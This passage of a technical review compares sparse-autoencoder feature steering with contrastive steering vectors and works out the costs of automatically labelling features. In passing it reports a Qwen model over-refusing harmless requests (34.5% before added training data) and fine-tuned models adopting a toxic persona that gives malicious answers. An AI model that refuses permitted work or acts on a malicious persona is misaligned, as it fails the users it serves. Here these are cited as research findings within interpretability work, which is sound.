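Labelled examples helped here but not in AxBench, probably partly because AxBench had to find a feature for every concept on its list, whereas *Steering LLMs?* kept only the best-fitting matches. As with the output score, good results for the remaining features don't show that a user with a particular topic in mind will find a feature for it.

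The two sides disagree less about practice than their papers' titles suggest. *Steering LLMs?* accepts that prompting is hard to beat, because developers train models to follow instructions, and it calls feature steering a form of "controlled damage" that is less useful in a finished product. It says steering is valuable in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label describes what the feature does. Wu and colleagues suggest that SAEs and directions learned from labelled data could complement each other.

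### When the same pairs can do without an SAE

Anyone with contrast pairs can compute a steering vector within minutes by subtracting the average activations of one side from those of the other. Training an SAE takes far more work, and many models don't have one. An SAE also loses some of the information in the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covers 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained on the model's own activations, even when the data were scarce, unbalanced or badly labelled.

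Needing several directions isn't in itself a reason to use an SAE either. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steered robots by comparing successful and failed attempts at a task. The method measures how much the activations vary along each direction in each group, then weakens every direction except those prominent in the successes and not in the failures. Using 15 attempts per task, it raised the average success rate by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and consistently beat both CAA and SAE steering. The useful signal occupied several directions, though only a small part of the space. Robot control is very different from personality in text, but the same calculation would work on contrast pairs.

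The best argument for using an SAE is that it lets a researcher inspect and edit the contrast. If the unkind sentences in a set of agreeableness pairs often contain "but", a CAA vector will include that difference, and the researcher can't see it by looking at the vector's 4,096 numbers. In an SAE, "but" may have its own feature, which the researcher can recognise and leave out. Separate features also allow finer control. For example, a researcher might want to make a model warmer without making it more compliant, which a single agreeableness vector can't do. Splitting and absorption limit this advantage, because the features may not divide the behaviour the way the researcher wants.

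The claim that an SAE filters out noise has weaker support. Liu and colleagues' results support it, Zhao and colleagues' results are mixed, and AxBench's results count against it. On personality, too, CAA was less stable than single features but had more effect on agreeableness and openness.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains the mixed record by distinguishing two kinds of task. In detection and steering, the user names a concept in advance, and there are many ways to act on it without an SAE. In discovery, the user wants to find the concept, such as a property of news headlines that predicts how many people engage with them. Researchers trained an SAE on headlines, picked the features that predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods of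 text analysis. Another study found a feature that nobody would have thought to build a probe for. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, a feature for "rabbit" is already active at the end of the first line, so the model has planned its rhyme in advance.

Unreliable features are also less of a problem in discovery than in steering. Once researchers have used a feature to form the hypothesis that surprise draws readers, they can label the headlines for surprise and test the idea without the SAE. In steering, a feature that misses half its cases directly harms the result.

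Peng and colleagues acknowledge two objections. One is that, even if the distinction holds, the most important problems, such as steering, involve known concepts. The other is that the distinction is too sharp, since better feature selection has already improved SAE steering. They don't rule out further progress there.

A contrastive search falls between the two kinds of task, because the user knows the behaviour but not which components of the model produce it. OpenAI's researchers knew that their fine-tuned models gave malicious answers, but they had not specified a toxic persona before the search found one. With the Big Five, the trait and its opposite are known from the start, so someone who only wants control would naturally try CAA or a good prompt first. The SAE is more useful when something goes wrong, because the tokens that activate a feature can suggest a reason, as they did for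 the openness feature's weak effect, while a CAA vector gives no such clue.

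## What labelling the method avoids and what remains

Zhang and colleagues present their method as a way to find features for a behaviour without large-scale labelling by people or language models. It does avoid such labelling for the features themselves. How much this saves depends on how many behaviours a researcher wants to study and on the price of automatic labelling, which ranges from a few hundred dollars to nearly $100,000 for a model like theirs.

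### How a program labels a feature

People cannot label a full set of dictionaries by hand. If one person spent five minutes on each of the 1.05 million features in the smaller Llama Scope SAEs, the job would take about 87,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, published an open-source procedure that replaces the person with language models:

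1. Run the model and the encoder over a large body of text, 10 million tokens in their case, and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it fires, and mark the tokens that activate it.
3. Ask a language model what the marked tokens have in common. Its short answer becomes the label.
4. Give the label and some new passages to a language model, and score the label by how well that model predicts the feature's activity.

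The oldest scoring method, simulation, has a model predict the feature's activation at every token and correlates the predictions with the real values. Paulo and colleagues added methods that take less compute. In detection, the model only predicts whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it gets a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are right.

Labels based only on passages with the strongest activations tend to be precise but miss the weaker ones, while labels based on passages from the full range can be too vague. Features that never fire can't be labelled. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% never fired in the 10 million tokens. The wording also varies from label to label. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free text with a structured language, which was as accurate and more consistent.

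### What a full set of labels costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated that describing a million features would cost $200, which looks low. At the prices in their own scoring estimates, the 40 passages alone would cost about $440 per million features. Scoring by detection would add $5,880 per million features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, or about $55,000 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Later studies report higher costs for describing features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that describing 540 features with GPT-4.1 cost about $5 and scoring the descriptions cost $45. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, put the cost of describing and scoring one feature with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini at $0.0235. Scoring can be much cheaper with a specialised model. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without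 Reading Them*, used Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, and estimated a cost of $58 per 100,000 features for detection.

The next table scales these prices up to 1.05 million features, assuming no bulk discount:

| Work | Model | Per feature | 1.05 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 | $0.0002 | $210 |
| Detection score | Llama 70B, 2024 | $0.0059 | $6,200 |
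| Detection score | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | $0.055 | $58,000 |
| Description | GPT-4.1, 2025 | $0.0093 | $9,700 |
| Description and scores | GPT-4.1 for the description, 2025 | $0.093 | $97,000 |
| Description and scores | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, 2026 | $0.0235 | $24,600 |
| Detection score | Jev, 2026 | $0.0006 | $610 |

The choice of model and the amount of scoring affect the cost more than the year does. A company could easily afford any of these sums, so labelling a full set of dictionaries for a single behaviour is possible but wasteful.

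### Why a label can mislead

A high score doesn't guarantee a good label. Chen examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. Passages that didn't activate the feature had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and passages that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and knew how many to expect on the inactive passages, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The language models that read the labels were right 83.8% of the time. The labels do contain information, though. On ordinary passages without such clues, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it read the correct label, and 0.01 when it read another feature's label.

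Even an accurate label usually describes what activates a feature, not what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words to do with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. To catch such features, they had a language model describe the effect of steering and scored the description by

intervention score = average of [log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | unsteered text)]

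A feature's intervention score is high if reading the steered text makes the feature's description much more likely. Features with poor fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better intervention scores, so a feature without a good label may still be useful for control.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that a label can also fail when its feature does affect the output. Their Qwen disclaimer feature is one example, but a Gemma 2 2B feature labelled as AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans gives cleaner evidence. Without steering, 97% of the model's answers to questions about its interests contained a disclaimer. Subtracting the feature at a strength of 200 reduced the share to 61%, as the label would suggest. But the model also began to speak as "we" in all 36 answers, compared with 6% before, which the label gave no reason to expect. Its vocabulary stayed about as varied as usual.

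They conclude that the label describes the feature's activation regime (the kind of text in which it is normally active) rather than its causal axis (how the output changes as steering moves the model along the feature's direction). To find the causal axis, they recommend a "steering grid", which tests the feature alone, together with related features, and against random directions, each at several strengths.

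Labels written for one feature at a time also can't describe effects that features have only in combination. Subtracting any one of three Qwen features at a strength of 500 left recipes and car repair instructions intact. Subtracting all three at that strength replaced the content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. Subtracting five other sets of three features never did this in 360 answers.

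It is unclear how common these failures are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further clear case, but Qwen's text had often degraded before any second effect could appear. They also took the activating texts from their own experiment, so a broader collection might have produced a better label.

### The account for one behaviour

The comparison below is for one behaviour in a model with 1.05 million features. It rests on these assumptions:

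- The contrast set has 500 pairs, and each text is 25 tokens long.
- The screen leaves 300 candidates. This is generous, since the psychologists' audit covered 723 candidates for five traits, or about 145 per trait.
- Each candidate needs 24 steered answers (six questions at four strengths), plus unsteered answers that all the candidates share.
- Writing a pair or judging a candidate costs $0.0235, the 2026 price for describing and scoring a feature. This is probably too high, because both tasks involve less text.
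- A search of the labels also gives 300 candidates, and the search itself is free.

| | Contrastive search | Labelling every feature |
|---|---|---|
| Text to run through the model and encoder | 25,000 tokens | 10 million tokens |
| Pairs for a language model to write | 500 ($12) | None |
| Features to describe and score | None | 1.05 million ($24,600) |
| Steered answers | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Candidates to judge | 300 ($7) | 300 ($7) |
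| Total fees | $19 | About $24,600 |

The figures exclude the cost of running the model. The steering tests appear in both columns because someone who finds a feature by its label still has to check what it does. The contrastive search therefore saves only the cost of finding candidates, but that is nearly all of the total cost for a single behaviour.

The method avoids labelling features, but it still needs labelled texts and human judgement about behaviour. Every text in the contrast set has a label for its pole, which the model supplied by following instructions when it wrote the pair. Experts checked the situations, and psychologists audited the candidates. If three psychologists each spent three minutes on each of 300 candidates, the audit would take 45 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost $2,250, far more than the $19 in fees.

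### When labels are worth the price

Labels cost a lot once, then serve every later question about the same dictionary. A new behaviour needs a new contrast set. If L is the cost of labelling every feature, c the cost of one contrast set and s the cost of searching the labels once, then labelling becomes cheaper when the number of behaviours exceeds

N = L / (c − s)

With *s* at zero and a language model writing the pairs unaided, *c* is $12. Expert checks raise it considerably. The model matched an average of 36 situations to each trait, so if three experts spent two minutes on each, the checks would take 3.6 hours and bring *c* to about $190. The break-even points are then:

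| Labels bought | Cost L | Behaviours, no expert checks | Behaviours, with expert checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions at the 2024 estimate | $210 | 18 | 2 |
| Descriptions with GPT-4.1 | $9,700 | About 810 | About 50 |
| Descriptions and scores in 2026 | $24,600 | About 2,050 | About 130 |

Few researchers will study hundreds of behaviours in one model, but many researchers can share a public database of labels. Paulo and colleagues have already released labels for several dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and anyone who uses those dictionaries can search them for free. However, labels only apply to the dictionary they were made for, so a new model or a retrained SAE needs new ones, while the same contrast pairs work on any model. The calculation also assumes that searching labels and contrasting examples find equally good candidates, which is doubtful for a broad disposition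 that no label mentions.

*Steering LLMs?* takes its labels from people's own tags rather than from a language model, and reports that for most forums the whole experiment can be run within 24 hours on a single server. But this works only for subjects that people tag, and few people tag posts for conscientiousness.

The best argument for labels is that they can reveal behaviours nobody thought to contrast. The Qwen Team used descriptions to look for gaps in their safety training data. A language model picked out features whose descriptions seemed relevant to safety, and the team checked which of these features no existing example activated. They then had a language model write new examples from the descriptions of those features. A contrastive search could not have started here because it needs the examples that were missing.

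In *Qwen-Scope*, training on 4,000 real and 4,000 such synthetic examples gave a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 real ones. The gain came entirely from harmless requests, of which the model refused 20.5% instead of 34.5%. Labels helped to find gaps in the data, but filling them did not make the model refuse more harmful requests, whose success rate rose slightly from 22% to 24%.

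### Labelling only the candidates

A researcher can also run the contrastive search first and label only the candidate features it finds. Describing and scoring 300 candidates costs about $7, at $0.0235 each.

Several projects already select features before labelling them. The study of language-specific features labelled only the 540 it had selected. Chen, He and Mesgarani call their version "prune first, interpret later". They work with cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs whose features write to several layers, and use gradients to estimate which features matter for a task. In Llama-3.2-1B, a prompt activates about 4,200 features, counting repeats. Labelling all of them would cost up to $98, while labelling the 100 most important costs at most $2.35. When they kept only 50, however, they lost a feature that links two people's names in a sentence, although the remaining features still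 reproduced some of the model's behaviour.

The choice of filter also affects the cost. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the idea to a protein model, keeping features that are stable across separately trained SAEs. This cuts the estimated cost of judging a dictionary of 2,048 features from about $420 to $43, but it requires training extra SAEs first, while a contrastive filter needs only one SAE.

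Labels are most useful for deciding which candidates to test first, as Vetter and colleagues did, and for spotting likely token cues. Morise found that a feature can contribute to steering without an obviously relevant label, so labels are a poor reason to reject a candidate outright.

A short list also makes it practical to label each feature more carefully. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose competing explanations for a feature and test them on prompts designed for the purpose. This produced better labels than writing them in one attempt. For features that pass the steering test, an agent could read the steered answers as well as the activating texts, so that the label also covers what the feature does.
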